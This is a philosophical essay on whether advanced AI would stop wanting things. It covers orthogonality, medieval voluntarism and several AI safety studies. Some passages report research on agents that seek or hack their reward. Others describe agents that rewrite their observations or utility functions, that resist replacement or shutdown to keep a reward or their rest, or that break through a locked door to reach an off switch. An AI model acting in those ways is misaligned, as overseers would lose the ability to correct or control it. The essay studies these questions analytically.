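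Nagel would dispute the general claim, since he thought that a belief could move someone without an earlier desire. But even if Jebari and Lundborg are right, that doesn't affect the argument from selection, because training is an outside influence. A machine that can't give itself a general goal might still get one from the people who train it, even if they never meant to provide one.

### Preferences and reward-seeking in trained models

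In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models already have consistent preferences. They asked models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from 500 short descriptions, and then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 percent of triples of outcomes formed a circle, where the model chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Random choices would produce circles in a quarter of triples. In more open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60 percent of the time.

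So these models don't answer as an indifferent agent would. But a model may give consistent answers because it has learned what people tend to prefer, and a consistent answer about an outcome doesn't show that the model would act to bring that outcome about. The questions also took one step to answer, and an agent with a goal has to stick to it over many steps.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) studied how models' errors change as the models spend longer reasoning and acting. They gave models the same problems many times and divided the errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors became, whereas a model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would show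 mostly bias. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but often not on hard ones.

This counts against the idea that a capable system would fail by pursuing the wrong aim with perfect consistency. It is weaker evidence against goals in general, because a system can have a goal and pursue it erratically, as a dart player with a shaky hand does. The measure is also the share of errors that are not systematic, so a model could make far fewer mistakes than its predecessor and still count as more incoherent, if most of the mistakes it stopped making were systematic.

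*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives more direct evidence about training. The researchers studied reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour a grader scores highly. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader was said to want.

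Drexler's 2019 report states in a heading that systems trained in this way do not seek rewards. He was right that they need not, since a system can get high scores by being good at chess without representing a score. But the experiment suggests that training can move a model towards pleasing its grader, even when nobody has asked it to. When the experimenters changed only what the model believed about the grader, the model changed its behaviour in the way one would expect if a high score were one of its goals.

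Van der Weij and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. They predict that making the training tasks more varied, while keeping the amount of computing the same, will favour strategies that work on all of them. Working out what the grader wants helps with nearly every task, unlike a narrow skill such as chess. A tendency to work this out would be a productive desire in Jebari and Lundborg's sense, since it could direct behaviour in many contexts. It would also have come from outside the machine, as they say such a desire must, though the people running the training might not have known they were supplying it.

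## The argument that advanced minds stop wanting

A machine that picked up goals in training might lose them as it came to understand more. The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that understanding could have this effect on people. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), he argues that everything in nature is fundamentally one blind striving, which he calls the will, and that people and animals seem separate only because our minds arrange the world in space and time.

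Schopenhauer says that knowledge normally serves the will by giving it motives, as when a hungry man sees a loaf and reaches for it. But someone may come to see that the separateness between people is an illusion, and then the suffering of strangers strikes him as his own. He also sees that suffering has no end, because it comes from wanting itself. Schopenhauer compares a satisfied wish to alms, which keep a beggar alive today so that he can be miserable again tomorrow. For a person who has understood this, knowledge stops supplying motives and becomes a "quieter" of the will, and he gives up sex, property and any concern for what happens to him.

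Schopenhauer thought that few people stop wanting through knowledge alone, and that most need some terrible experience. He tells the story of Ramon Llull, who pursued a woman for a long time until she opened her dress and showed him a breast eaten away by cancer. Llull left the court of Majorca and went into the wilderness to do penance.

We might expect a person who felt everyone's suffering as his own to help rather than withdraw. Schopenhauer answers that when help satisfies one want, another replaces it. That seems too gloomy about people, who often enjoy wanting something, as when they are hungry before a good dinner. His answer also doesn't apply to an agent like the Vulcan, who works on her vaccine without ever being disappointed. She could learn that other beings suffer from wanting things, but she would have no suffering of her own to escape.

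Schopenhauer adds that the will can return, and that saints have to suppress it with fasting and hardship. A man who fasts to stay free of wants prefers that freedom to having them return, so he still has a goal in the thin sense. Schopenhauer could reply that nobody achieves this freedom on purpose, because it comes suddenly, as Christians say grace does. That may be true of Llull's conversion, but he probably did his penance on purpose.

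### Shanahan's post-reflective machine

In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, makes a related argument about machines. *Satori* is a Zen Buddhist word for awakening. The singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a process in which each generation of AI designs a more intelligent one. Shanahan asks what a mind better than ours would be like if it were not just a faster or larger version of a human mind.

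He describes a series of stages. Infants and many animals are non-reflective because they can't distinguish how things seem from how they are. A pre-reflective creature can, so it forms and tests hypotheses and knows it may be wrong. A reflective creature also asks, as Descartes did, whether it might be wrong about everything, an idea it may get from philosophy or *The Matrix*. It can doubt everything except its own thinking, so it comes to see itself as a self cut off from the world. It then worries about how minds relate to bodies and whether it would survive being copied into a computer.

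A post-reflective creature has been through all this reflection and stopped. It no longer thinks there is a deep fact about the self, and it has no better theory of the self to offer. Shanahan finds hints of this condition in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and in Buddhism. He mentions a Zen exercise in which a man hangs from a tree by his teeth while someone below asks him a profound question. The man can't answer without falling to his death, but staying silent would avoid the question.

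The argument from these stages to the end of wanting runs roughly as follows:

1. Any mind that can investigate the world must distinguish appearance from reality, and so can come to think of itself as a separate self.
2. A conscious mind that thinks of itself in this way suffers from it, for instance by fearing its own extinction.
3. If such a mind understands that it could be free of this suffering, it will be motivated to free itself.
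4. A machine could succeed where people rarely do, because evolution has not built a commitment to the self into it.
5. A mind without that commitment has no evident motive to reproduce or improve itself.
6. So an intelligence explosion might stop when it produced such a mind.

To support line 4, Shanahan adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell about creatures that often split in two and merge with one another. Each creature inherits the memories of those it came from. They would have little use for the idea of a lasting self. If one of them doubted everything, as Descartes did, it might conclude only that there is thought, not that it is the one thinking. Such creatures are easier to imagine as software, which is easy to copy.

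Line 2 is doubtful for some machines, because a machine that planned well and never suffered would have no reason to look for a way out. The Vulcan raises the same difficulty for Schopenhauer's argument. Shanahan, though, suggests that sophisticated thinking needs a great many processes working together towards a purpose, and that it is natural to call something conscious, and capable of suffering, if others can thwart its purpose and threaten its integrity.

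Shanahan does not claim that superintelligence will be harmless, and he accepts that there could be any number of powerful and destructive AIs that never reach the last stage. He also doesn't tie the stages to levels of intelligence. A machine might lose its sense of self at a human level of intelligence, or only after becoming vastly superhuman. He says that he isn't making predictions, and that we may not have the concepts needed to make them. In *Transcript for Interview with Murray Shanahan on AI Consciousness* (Bi, 2025), he called his paper "a very speculative, slightly bonkers, crazy paper".

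Shanahan calls post-reflective awakening a possible "motivational defeater" for the singularity. He took the term from Chalmers, the philosopher who imagined the Vulcans. Chalmers had argued that machines will probably create much more intelligent machines unless something stops them. A catastrophe or a shortage of resources might stop them, or there might be a motivational defeater, meaning that the machines aren't interested in creating successors or decide against it.

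In *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators, Chalmers finds it striking that Shanahan's superintelligent beings hold the views Shanahan himself likes best. He jokes that, by the same reasoning, they will certainly be dualists like him. He thinks they are more likely to have philosophical insights we haven't anticipated. This is a good reason not to be confident about line 4, though Shanahan does give an argument for it. It doesn't support the opposite view either, because one of those insights might be a reason to stop wanting.

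### What remains without a self

Line 5 depends on what a mind loses when it loses its sense of self. It would probably lose any wish to be remembered, to outdo its rivals or to live forever. But many goals aren't about the person who has them. Someone can want malaria eradicated whether or not she thinks there is a deep fact about who she is.

In a footnote about people who may have overcome the ordinary sense of self, Shanahan himself mentions Thích Quảng Đức, the Buddhist monk who burned himself to death in South Vietnam and stayed composed throughout. Shanahan takes this to suggest that the monk had an unusual disregard for his own survival, though he adds that a martyr who expects to be reborn still believes in a lasting self. But Quảng Đức was protesting against religious oppression. Even if he had given up his sense of self, he still had a goal, and he chose the place and method to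 serve it. Similarly, the Buddha no longer craved anything when he travelled to Benares, but he still preferred to teach people who would understand.

Losing the self might remove an obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Suppose a machine is trying to cure a disease and could design a successor that would do the job better but would replace it. Fear of its own extinction would give the machine a reason not to build the successor. Without that fear, its only concern is the disease, so it builds the successor. Shanahan says there is no reason to expect a post-reflective machine to improve itself. This is true if the machine has no other goals, but he hasn't shown that.

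A defender could say that other goals depend on the self less obviously, and that perhaps we care about distant strangers only because we first cared about ourselves and then extended that concern to others. That may be how human concern developed, but a feeling can outlast its origins, and a machine's goals may have a different history. Schopenhauer recognized that seeing through the separateness of things isn't enough to end wanting. On his account, it first makes a person compassionate, and he gives up wanting only when he also concludes that suffering can't be cured.

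### Agents that control their own reward

An agent could also stop pursuing what its makers intended without any insight into the self. Computer scientists have described how an agent that is trying to receive rewards may find a way to give them to itself.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) model this with a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Their agents are idealised learners too powerful for any real computer to run. One of them receives a reward between 0 and 1 with its observations at each step, and tries to maximise it. Once this agent is confident enough that it has a delusion box, it uses the box to set the reward to 1 and keep it there.

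Let *p* be the probability that the box exists, and *r* the average reward the agent would earn without using it. If the agent tries the box, it can expect at least *p*, because it gets 1 if the box works. If it ignores the box, it can expect at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), which assumes that it would earn the full reward in a world without a box. Trying the box therefore has the higher expected reward once *p* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that earns 0.5 by ordinary work will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

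Ring and Orseau think the same thing would happen to some agents that don't seek rewards. Suppose an agent's goal is to warm a room, and it counts the goal as achieved when its thermometer reads 20 degrees. It can use the box to show itself that reading. An agent that tries to predict its observations can use the box to make them all the same. But an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone at least most of the time, because it can't learn about the world from observations it wrote itself.

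An agent that sets its own reward can still have a reason to act. It has everything it was trying to get, and nothing outside the box could give it more, but it can lose what it has if the environment can change its program. In Ring and Orseau's simplest case, the environment can replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always sets the output of the box to 0. They show that the best version of the reward-seeking agent then acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own program intact.

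So the agent still has a goal, because it ranks receiving 1 above receiving 0. While nobody threatens it, it may look as idle as the woman in the armchair. If someone tries to replace its program, it has the same reason to act as she has when someone opens the window. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a person on drugs, it can still reason and take in information.

### When an agent prefers its own termination

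An agent that maximises rewards may also prefer not to exist. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn about any environment a computer could simulate. At each step, AIXI assigns probabilities to what it might observe next, and these can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that AIXI will die, meaning that it will stop observing and acting.

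A dead agent receives no rewards, so death counts as 0 in the agent's calculations even though nobody has assigned it a value. Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about a version of the agent that knows its environment. If its rewards can't be negative and it has an option with positive value, it will avoid any action that leads to certain death. If all its rewards are negative, it will take an action that leads to certain death when one is available.

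Suppose the agent can terminate itself now or continue for ten more steps with a reward of 0.4 at each. Continuing is worth 4 and termination is worth 0, so it continues. Now suppose the programmers subtract 1 from every reward. Lowering every option by the same amount wouldn't change which is best, but termination is still worth 0 because a dead agent has no rewards to lower. Continuing now brings −0.6 a step, or −6 in total, so the agent terminates itself. To restore the original preference, the programmers would have to give death an explicit value of −1 a step.

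| Reward for each step alive | Value of each step dead | Ten steps alive | Ten steps dead | What the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Continuing |
| −0.6 | 0 | −6 | 0 | Termination |
| −0.6 | −1 | −6 | −10 | Continuing |

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a safety device, because an agent that wanted to end itself might do so as soon as it was able to, before it improved itself enough to become dangerous. They add that such an agent would itself be a risk and would need a fairly safe way to destroy itself. If the only off switch were behind a locked door, for example, the agent would have a reason to break the door down.

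An agent like this has a goal in the thin sense, since it ranks termination above continuing and acts accordingly. It also still responds to rewards, and would carry on if the programmers raised its reward to 0.1 a step. Schopenhauer similarly thought that a person who takes his own life still wants to live, but not under the conditions he has been given, so suicide expresses the will rather than escaping it. The agent has no goal after it terminates itself, but only because it no longer exists, and the claim about quiescence was that a capable mind would go on existing and want nothing.

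### Keeping a goal and giving it up

An agent could become quiescent while still running by changing its goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagine a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its designers intend it to look for good moves, but it discovers a bug that lets it type a command that rewrites its utility function to return 1 whatever happens. It then has the highest possible utility without winning any games.

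Whether the agent would type the command depends on how it evaluates its future. Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. This agent would type the command, because afterward it would regard everything as perfect. They call an agent realistic if it foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by the utility function it has now. A realistic chess player wouldn't type the command, because it wants to win games and foresees that its later self would be satisfied with any move and so win fewer. A third kind, the ignorant agent, doesn't consider how changing itself would affect its later choices, so it is indifferent to the change and might make it by accident.

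A utility of 1 for everything ranks no outcome above another, so the hedonistic agent may end up without a goal. That depends on whether "everything" includes being switched off. If utility stops when the agent does, as with AIXI, running is worth 1 and being switched off is worth 0, so the agent has a reason to stop people from shutting it down or restoring its old utility function. If being switched off also counts as 1, it has no such reason. Everitt and colleagues mention both outcomes but leave open when each would occur. An agent with the second ranking would be quiescent because of its utility function rather than any understanding of the world.

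Bostrom's claim that agents have reason to keep their final goals is about realistic agents. If an agent wants paperclips and expects to stop wanting them, it can also expect fewer paperclips. Bill Hibbard proved a version of this claim in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for agents that change themselves only when the change is an improvement by their present standards. Everitt and colleagues proved a stronger version, that even if a realistic agent breaks ties at random, any changes it makes to itself will leave it acting as well as before by its original utility function.

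This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that capable minds reason their way into wanting nothing. If a machine is trying to cure a disease and can foresee that thinking about the self will make it stop caring about the disease, it has a reason to avoid the subject. However, the argument applies only to changes the agent can foresee and prevent. Llull didn't expect to lose interest in the woman he was pursuing, and a machine might lose a goal in the same way, by learning something it had no reason to avoid.

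In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals, even when it can foresee them changing. Bostrom's thesis is about taking suitable means to one's ends, not about which ends are worth having. An agent is irrational in this sense only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take any means to it.

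A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she leaves the wall half finished, but she no longer wants it blue, so she isn't failing at anything she wants. According to the paper's argument, she was never irrational.

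The critic replies that she was irrational on the first day, when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted the wall to be blue, and it wouldn't get painted unless she kept that goal. Southan and his co-authors anticipated this objection, and answer that it isn't irrational for people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they won't have when the failure comes. It is usually irrational to throw away something we will need for a goal, but they make an exception when that thing is the goal itself.

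The critic seems to be right about Marian. On the first day, she wants the wall to be blue whether or not she still cares about it later. Suppose a man wants his neighbour's tomatoes to live and has promised to water them tomorrow. He knows that if he goes out drinking tonight, he won't care about them in the morning. It would be odd for him to say that drinking doesn't threaten what he wants. Drinking would be a good plan if he wanted only to avoid failing at his own aims, but few people want only that.

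In the discussion, Southan concedes that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. He says the paper doesn't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. It argues only that they could do so without being irrational. He also accepts as plausible that people will build machines that judge the future by the goals they have now, as humans mostly do. Another participant says that the alternatives he can write as formulas would, like Everitt's hedonistic agents, want to switch at once to a very easy goal.

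If Southan and his co-authors are right, a perfectly rational agent may drop its goals and end up wanting nothing, but it may equally well keep them or swap them for others. So the timing problem weakens one argument against quiescence but gives no reason to expect quiescence.

### An agent that values rest

An advanced machine that came to prefer rest would have a goal and a reason to protect it, like the machine that valued its own contemplation. People might want to put it back to work, which would threaten its rest. Ring and Orseau note that an agent looking for somewhere safe to use its delusion box might hide, remove the threats or negotiate, and a machine that valued rest would have the same options.

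A machine that disliked effort wouldn't necessarily do anything terrible to protect its rest. Defending itself would take effort, so it might prefer to hide in an old server. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues more generally that even if many agents have some reason to avoid being shut down, it takes substantial further assumptions to conclude that shutting them down would be catastrophically difficult. How hard a machine would fight for its rest would depend on how much it cared about the future, how likely it was to be disturbed, and what else it valued.

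A machine that didn't mind whether it rested might be just as still as one that wanted to rest, but it would have no reason to object if someone gave it a task or cut off its power. The argument that advanced minds would become inactive and harmless requires this kind of indifference. Schopenhauer's saint comes close to it, except that he deliberately fasts.

### What models do without a task

Language models give some evidence of what present AI systems do when nobody asks them for anything in particular. In May 2025, Anthropic reported on conversations between two instances of its model Claude. According to *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), the model had only a minimal, open-ended instruction to interact with another copy of itself. The conversations tended to move from philosophy to consciousness and then to spiritual language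 about unity and gratitude. Some ended in little more than emoji and blank space. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points.

Later models from other companies do much the same. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) had models talk to each other and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort each conversation into one of six phases, the last two being spiritual or meditative convergence and "symbolic compression". Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself all reached these two phases in the first half of their conversations and stayed there. Some other conversations never reached them, and conversations by the same model tended to end similarly.

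These models may end up talking about oneness because of their training text and the way they respond to each other, rather than because they have nothing left to want. They learned to write from an enormous amount of human text, including mystical poetry, Buddhist discourses and many stories about machines that become conscious. When two people in a story or on a forum agree warmly about consciousness for long enough, they often end up talking about oneness. Two copies of one model also share the same tendencies. If the model tends to answer each message a little more warmly than the last, both copies will do so, and over thirty exchanges these small increases add up to extreme warmth.

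The results do not suggest that capability leads to bliss. Flash Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models, reached it easily. But the 2025 study of self-referential processing, which told models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to keep their attention on their own processing, did find a link with size. The models described having experiences, and the effect was stronger in newer and larger ones. That could be because larger models understand more about themselves, but they are also better at continuing a text in the way its opening suggests.

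A model can also talk about stillness without being still. An experimenter could apply the test of the open window by interrupting a blissful conversation with a request to fix some software. If the model simply fixed the software, there would be little reason to think it had valued the bliss. If it kept trying to return to the conversation, it would be behaving as though it had a goal.

Models left alone often give themselves tasks. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time, three times each, for ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the system immediately started it again with that note. Outside its own text, the agent could only store memories and send messages to a human operator.

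In seven of the eighteen runs, the agents set themselves projects. One agent, based on OpenAI's o3, worked on how ants find food by following scent trails. It invented an algorithm that also used repellent scents, worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a program it had no way to run, and spent the last cycle looking for bugs in it. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes, and it called this a fascinating result. In the other seven runs, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature.

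None of the agents settled into doing nothing, but this is weak evidence against quiescence, because open-ended exploration was itself a task they had been given. The instructions described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to "proactively choose what to explore". The operator told the Gemini agent much the same when it asked about its purpose. The agents also had no way to stop, because the system restarted them after every cycle.

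The activity an agent chose depended a good deal on the model. All the runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all those with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design, not real self-awareness. If capability alone led minds towards projects or contemplation, models of roughly similar ability would be unlikely to divide by manufacturer.

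In a more recent experiment, agents with fewer demands on them did rather little. *OpenLife* (2026) put six agents on Discord, a chat service, and counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written anything in the previous fifteen minutes. At first, nearly all the agents' messages were reactions to people or to each other. The researchers regarded this as a shortcoming and changed the set-up, and most messages eventually became spontaneous. Later they gave each agent a basic income of $15 a day to keep it running, and the agents wrote less overall. The early silence probably occurred because the agents had learned to answer messages and nobody had sent them any, rather than because they were content.

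## Whether perfect understanding settles what an agent wants

What these agents did when left alone depended mostly on how people had trained and instructed them. A mind that understood far more might work out what is worth doing and want to do it for that reason. If so, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis could fail at the highest levels of intelligence, because every mind that understood enough would want the same things. Medieval philosophers had a similar disagreement about whether understanding settles what God and people want, and historians call the two sides intellectualists and voluntarists.

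### The lord and the lamp-bearer

Intellectualists held that the intellect judges what is good and the will naturally follows. Voluntarists held that the will can go against the intellect's judgement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason*, the voluntarist Henry of Ghent compared the will to a lord who decides where to go, and the intellect to the servant who carries the lamp. Augustine had already concluded, from his own theft of pears and from the sin of the angels, that the will can choose what the intellect rejects.

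Aquinas was an intellectualist. The encyclopedia illustrates his view with Fifi LaRue, a character created by Ralph McInerny. Fifi sees a travel poster, thinks Rome would be nice and wishes to go. She judges that a taxi to the airport would be better than the crowded bus, so she chooses the taxi. Each act of her will follows a judgement, but nothing forces her to judge as she does. If she had cared more about money, she might have thought about the fare. Aquinas held that no particular good in this life is perfect, so we can always think about its flaws. Only a perfect good would have none, which fits his view that God necessarily wills his own goodness but doesn't have to will a world.

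Even for an intellectualist, perfect understanding may leave much of what an agent wants unsettled, because understanding needs an inclination to guide. Fifi uses her intellect to find something good, but her will was already inclined towards good things. Aquinas thought that anything with an intellect has such a will. If engineers could build the intellect without the inclination, his account would give us no reason to expect the machine to pursue anything.

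John Duns Scotus, who died in 1308, was a voluntarist with reservations. He is notorious for claiming that everything other than God is good because God wills it, which suggests that God could have made the most hideous acts good. Borland, in *The ethics and voluntarism of John Duns Scotus*, argues that Scotus was less radical than this. God's own goodness doesn't depend on God's will, so some rules hold whatever God decides. According to Peped's *Duns Scotus*, an extract on a teaching website, these rules are all prohibitions, against hating God, worshipping other gods and showing God irreverence. The commandments about how to treat other people could have been different, but they are "highly consonant" with the fixed ones. Borland and Hillman, in *Scotus and God's Arbitrary Will*, take this harmony to show that God didn't choose them arbitrarily. On a common reading, William of Ockham,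 a generation later, dropped even this harmony and based morality on God's will alone.

Descartes went further than Scotus. He had said that when people clearly perceive what they should do, they are no longer indifferent about doing it. In the sixth set of *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies*, Marin Mersenne and other critics pointed out that God perceives everything clearly, so on this view he could never have been indifferent between making this world, another world or none. Descartes replied that God was completely indifferent, because nothing was good until God willed it. God's will made things good, much as a king makes a law.

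Descartes said the same of mathematics. He held that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles because God willed it, although he admitted that he had no idea how God could have made twice four anything but eight. He also called such truths necessary, and *Descartes on Modality and the Eternal Truths* describes an apparent conflict between their necessity and their dependence on God's will. Descartes was therefore a voluntarist about God. His view of people was close to intellectualism, because he thought that they find what is good and true already settled by God, and that they embrace it more freely the more clearly they see it.

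### How far Bostrom agrees with the voluntarists

Bostrom and the voluntarists both deny that we can work out what an agent wants from how much it understands. We couldn't tell whether Descartes's God would make a world if we knew only that he was all-knowing, just as we can't tell whether a machine will make medicines or paperclips if we know only that it plans superbly.

Descartes and Bostrom disagree about goodness. For Descartes, whatever God wills is good because he wills it, so God can't fail to want what is good. Bostrom doesn't suggest that paperclips become good when a machine wants them. His thesis leaves open whether anything is objectively good, and if something is, a machine might ignore it. The voluntarists were also defending the freedom of the will, which is why Henry's lord can turn round whenever he likes. By contrast, Bostrom's machine doesn't usually choose its final goal.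 The goal comes from its makers or its training, and the machine then has reason to keep it.

Bostrom also means less by "intelligence" than the medievals meant by "intellect". He means only skill at planning, and Aquinas could agree that a superb planner with a poor grasp of goodness might pursue almost anything. Bostrom uses this narrow definition to defend his thesis against people who reject Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone. He says that even if some beliefs can, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. It might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs, or be so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires. Even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them.

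These replies work, but they make the thesis less relevant to perfect understanding, because an agent that can't comprehend some facts doesn't understand everything, however well it plans.

### Swinburne's perfectly free being

Swinburne's argument is about a being that does understand everything relevant. In the version that Swinburne (2010) gives in *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe*, it runs roughly as follows:

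1. Some actions are better than others, and an all-knowing being knows which.
2. Anyone who believes that an action is good thereby has a desire to do it, in proportion to how good they believe it is.
3. Only a non-rational desire, meaning one that is out of proportion to the believed worth of the action, could lead someone to do anything worse.
4. A perfectly free being has no non-rational desires.
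5. So a being that is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly free always does the best action, if there is one.

A man who believes he should visit his mother has some desire to go, but he may want to watch television more. Swinburne's God has no competing desires of this kind. *The Perfect Goodness of God* (2013), a blog post on an earlier version of the argument, explains that Swinburne also used the argument to defend the idea of a perfectly good person as coherent. If a perfectly free and all-knowing person could exist, and any such person would be perfectly good, then a perfectly good person could exist.

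Swinburne thinks there is often no single best action. It would have been just as good for God to make Uranus spin in the other direction, and however many planets with living things he makes, one more would be better. In the first kind of case, God picks one of the equally good actions. In the second, he does something good and nothing bad. So even on Swinburne's view, someone who knew every moral truth couldn't predict everything God would do.

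The argument assumes that there are objective reasons for action, that the agent can know them, and that knowing them moves the agent to act. Murphy denies that a perfect being has the reasons Swinburne supposes. Swinburne replies in *God's Moral Goodness* and still maintains that an all-powerful person would be "best-acting". Followers of Hume deny that the knowledge alone would move anyone to act.

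Even if Swinburne is right, his conclusion may not apply to the machines people build. A machine that has learned to please its grader does so whether or not that is good, so it seems to have a non-rational desire in Swinburne's sense. It might know what would be best, have some inclination to do it, and please the grader anyway.

### Whether a clever machine would question its goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to argue from intelligence to ethics without assuming that moral knowledge motivates anyone. He starts from the practical difficulty that nobody can fully write down even the goal of maximising paperclips. It is unclear, for example, whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. If something counts only when a person might use it to hold paper together, the machine would have to leave some people alive to achieve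 its goal. A machine with a complicated goal will therefore have to learn what its goal is.

It isn't obvious how an agent could learn a final goal. If it corrects its goal by some standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He answers that an agent can make a vague goal more precise by finding the version that best fits its beliefs and other goals. When Scrooge comes to value cheer over cash, we think he has gained a better goal, not just a different one. Petersen thinks the demand for coherence can guide such a change but is too formal to be a goal itself.

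He then argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. His example is Hortense, the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday because it saves a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital.

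Petersen then argues that a machine that can copy itself will see no sharp line between its future self and a successor that shares its goals, or between itself and the people from whom it inherited those goals. It will try to make its goal fit with theirs, and eventually with everyone's, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. He makes an exception for a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify in advance, such as making clips of one exact alloy, shape and size.

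The step back to the machine's makers is the least convincing. An agent wants its successors to share its goals because they will then pursue what it wants now. It has no such reason to share the goals of its predecessors. A woman who writes a will wants her children to respect it, but that doesn't commit her to carrying out her great-grandfather's wishes. Knowing what its makers meant would be very useful to a machine that wanted to do it, but a machine that wanted something else could learn this and keep pursuing its own goals. Coherence alone doesn't rule out terrible goals either. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who tries to maximise suffering.

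Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who think AI might wipe out humanity rely on two meanings of "intelligence". When they say that a superintelligence would escape our control, they mean general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. When they say that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, they mean only skill at reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but the two can't be combined into an argument because the senses differ. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goal and revise it, as people do.

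Müller and Cannon imagine an improved Go program that realises it can't win if someone turns it off, so it is already thinking about things outside the game. They ask why such a program couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They compare it to a general, who, unlike a foot soldier following orders, may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But the general is still looking for means to victory, and the comparison would support their argument only if she also asked whether the war was worth winning.

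In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that the Go program could consider such thoughts but would reject them, as it would reject the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. For a program that cares only about winning, he says, "better" means "more wins". By the same standard, a paperclip maximiser would normally keep its goal. It might switch to preserving ecosystems if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it found, but promised to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> in return for the switch.

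His claim about meaning is doubtful. A chess player who says that his daughter's wedding is more important than a tournament doesn't mean that attending the wedding will win him more games, and a clever program would know this. But Häggström has a better reply. If we define "worse" as "containing more suffering and less pleasure", the program can agree that killing everyone would be worse and still care only about Go.

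Dung develops this reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. He grants that a superintelligence might be best at saying what one ought to do, and might write excellent ethics papers, but says it might not care. Moral internalists object that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41 percent of the philosophers who specialise in such questions accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45 percent rejected it or leaned against it.

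Dung thinks that even a strong version of internalism wouldn't protect us. Suppose a professor of ethics gives perfect advice and never feels moved to follow it. Internalists usually say that he isn't making genuine moral judgements, not that he can't exist. On their view, he may be using words like "ought" without fully meaning them. They would have to say the same of a machine that tells us killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips.

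Dung's point affects machines more than Swinburne's God. An all-knowing being has, by definition, every true moral belief, so if nobody can have those beliefs without the motivation, it has the motivation too. We can't settle by definition what a machine believes. We can observe that it predicts, plans and answers questions well, but the professor does too, so these abilities don't settle what it believes.

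Häggström accepts that most of his argument would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them made the agent act accordingly. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it. Swinburne makes nearly the same assumptions, but Häggström's version has to hold for every sufficiently intelligent agent, including those with strong desires for something else.

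### When the agent has no goal to begin with

A paperclip maximiser resists moral argument because it judges every proposal by how many paperclips would result. The machine that the engineers switched on without a goal has no reason to refuse a better goal, but it also has no reason to look for one.

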